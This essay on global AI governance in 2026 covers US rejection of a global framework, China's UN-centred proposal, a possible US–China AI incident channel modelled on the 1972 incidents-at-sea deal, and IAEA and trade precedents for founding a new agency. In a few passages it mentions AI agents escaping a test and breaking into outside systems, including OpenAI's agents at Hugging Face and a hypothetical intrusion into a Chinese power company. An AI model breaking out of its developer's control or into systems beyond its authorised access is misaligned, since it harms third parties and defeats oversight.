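The United States rejected a global framework well before the September meetings. On 25 June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at the summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he told governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" and instead offered partnerships among free-market economies.

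Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the refusal at the Security Council on 23 September. He said worries about control did not justify pausing AI development or constraining it with a new global structure, and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

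The refusal makes sense if American officials believe that their companies lead and that other states would use a global body to slow them down. But keeping the lead would not protect American hospitals and banks from a foreign model, or from an American one that escaped its developer's control. The refusal also leaves room for narrower cooperation, since the American institute belongs to the testing network and the administration has been willing to discuss incidents with China.

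China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued the opposite at the Security Council meeting. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and developing countries to have a larger say, and called for an early global framework based on broad consensus. He asked states to improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. On military AI, he said humans must keep the final decision and states should avoid an arms race. He attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology and invited more countries to join WAICO.

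China is therefore "not opposed to international oversight" within the UN, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) put it. But it is unclear how much oversight China would accept, and Xinhua's account does not commit it to inspections or to limits on its own models. A framework that requires broad consensus would also let China, or any other country, resist strict duties. China gives up little by supporting global governance as long as the United States prevents it. The only way to test the offer would be to propose something specific, such as joint tests of a Chinese model and an American one.

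### The US–China channel

The United States and China had begun talking about AI before Trump's second term. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By the 2026 General Assembly, the two governments had a deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation calls "narrow".

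An arrangement like this could keep a country from mistaking an accident for an attack. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China might take the intrusion for an attack by the American government and retaliate. A quick message explaining the accident and giving technical details for stopping the agents could prevent this, if China believed it.

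The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union is an encouraging precedent. The two countries signed it after a series of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It set rules for keeping a safe distance and signalling intentions, and their naval officers met every year to review incidents. The meetings continued even when relations were very bad, as in the early 1980s. The agreement needed no court and did not limit the size of either fleet.

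A government may learn about an AI incident only if the company notices and reports it, whereas a captain knows at once that two ships have nearly collided. It was outside researchers who discovered OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would therefore depend on strong reporting laws in both countries. It would also leave risk limits and inspections to later talks. Smaller countries would have no right to hear what the two powers told each other, even when the incident affected them.

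### A universal treaty or a group that widens

Governments that want more than this could negotiate a treaty open to every state from the start, as Singapore's proposal implies. Or a few willing states could adopt rules and let others join later, roughly as the Paris signatories have begun to do.

A universal treaty would be more legitimate and would leave developers fewer places to escape to. The leading states could delay it for years, but a treaty the majority adopted without them might achieve little. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons after less than four months of negotiations, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

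A small group can move faster and set stricter rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975 with seven states that exported nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and now has 48 members that coordinate their export controls. Such groups can also become difficult to join. The members admit newcomers by consensus, and India, which applied in 2016, has still not been admitted.

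Membership is a bigger problem for a small AI group. The UN Panel found that the United States and China had 90 percent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters in 2025. A group that included neither could supervise at most the remaining 10 percent. Its members would still have some influence, because Dutch and Japanese companies supply essential chipmaking equipment and American companies want to sell their models in Europe. Such a group could require tests as a condition of sale, but it would have much less control over models that companies use only internally.

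The founding of the IAEA combined the two routes:

- On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly.
- The Soviet Union was unwilling at first, so the United States began drafting the Statute with seven other states, all of them friendly.
- The Soviet Union agreed to join the negotiations in 1955, and in early 1956 a group of twelve states, which also included India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia, revised the draft.
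- In October 1956 a conference of 81 states approved the Statute unanimously. It came into force on 29 July 1957.

The process took three years and almost eight months. If governments had started on the day of Balakrishnan's speech and moved at the same pace, an AI agency would legally exist in May 2030, but it would still have to hire and train its inspectors. If training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, developers would by then need only about one fifty-fifth of the compute they needed on the day of the speech to reach the same capability.

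Eisenhower also had advantages that Singapore and Norway lack. The United States led the field, wanted the agency, and could offer nuclear materials and know-how to countries that joined. In 2026, by contrast, the leading state is refusing. Still, the history shows that a major power that refuses at first can later change its mind, and that drafting without it can be worthwhile if the text leaves room for it to join.

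Governments have agreed on less demanding organisations and treaties much faster. WAICO took less than a year from proposal to signing. The Council of Europe (2024) adopted its AI convention about two years after negotiations began. That convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national defence and has no inspectors. Guterres's one-year deadline is therefore realistic for a framework of principles and procedures, but not for a treaty that lets foreign officials enter data centres.

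### The case for strengthening what exists

Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi make the best-known academic case against a new central body in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024). They argue that a new body would face two obstacles. States compete over AI for money and power, so they are unwilling to accept limits. International institutions are also working badly, because their members distrust each other and block decisions. Governments would probably either fail to found a new body or give it no real power.

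Roberts and colleagues therefore prefer to improve the many overlapping organisations that already deal with AI, by giving them more capacity and having them coordinate their work. The events of 2026 support much of their argument. The Scientific Panel and the testing network produced useful work with modest mandates, while the United States refused any new global structure. Even the leaders who signed the September Call wanted UN members to build on existing mechanisms.

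One reply is that better coordination cannot create a power that none of the participants has. Even if the ITU, the IAEA and the Scientific Panel worked together perfectly, they could not make a company show them an unreleased model or order a data centre to stop a training run. A government or treaty would have to grant those powers. Roberts and colleagues could answer that states will refuse to grant such powers to any body, old or new. They may well be right for now, but a serious accident could change governments' minds quickly, as the financial crisis did in 2009. A draft plan for an agency would then be more useful than a plan for better coordination.

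Existing institutions also suffer from the distrust that Roberts and colleagues describe, and they have had more time to accumulate rules that make it worse, such as the WTO's rule on appointing appeal judges and the IAEA's rule on regional groups. A new treaty could avoid such rules from the start, but an existing body would have to persuade the members that benefit from them to give them up.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered the same choice in their 2020 paper *Fragmentation and the Future*. They warned that a scattered system lets states and companies choose whichever forum suits them best. For example, a developer that disliked the Paris signatories' tests might seek a more lenient certificate elsewhere. But they thought a badly designed central body could be worse than none, because governments might be stuck with it for decades. This is a serious danger for AI, where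 nobody yet knows which thresholds or tests will still make sense in five years.

Governments can make this choice separately for each function. Scientific assessment, test methods and incident reporting can start in existing bodies because they need few new legal powers. Inspection and licensing need powers that only a new treaty or a Security Council decision could provide. If governments start with the easier functions, they should set a date for deciding on the rest, because temporary arrangements tend to last. After the Second World War, governments planned an International Trade Organization and adopted the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade as a stopgap. The US Congress never approved the organisation, and the agreement governed world trade for 47 years.
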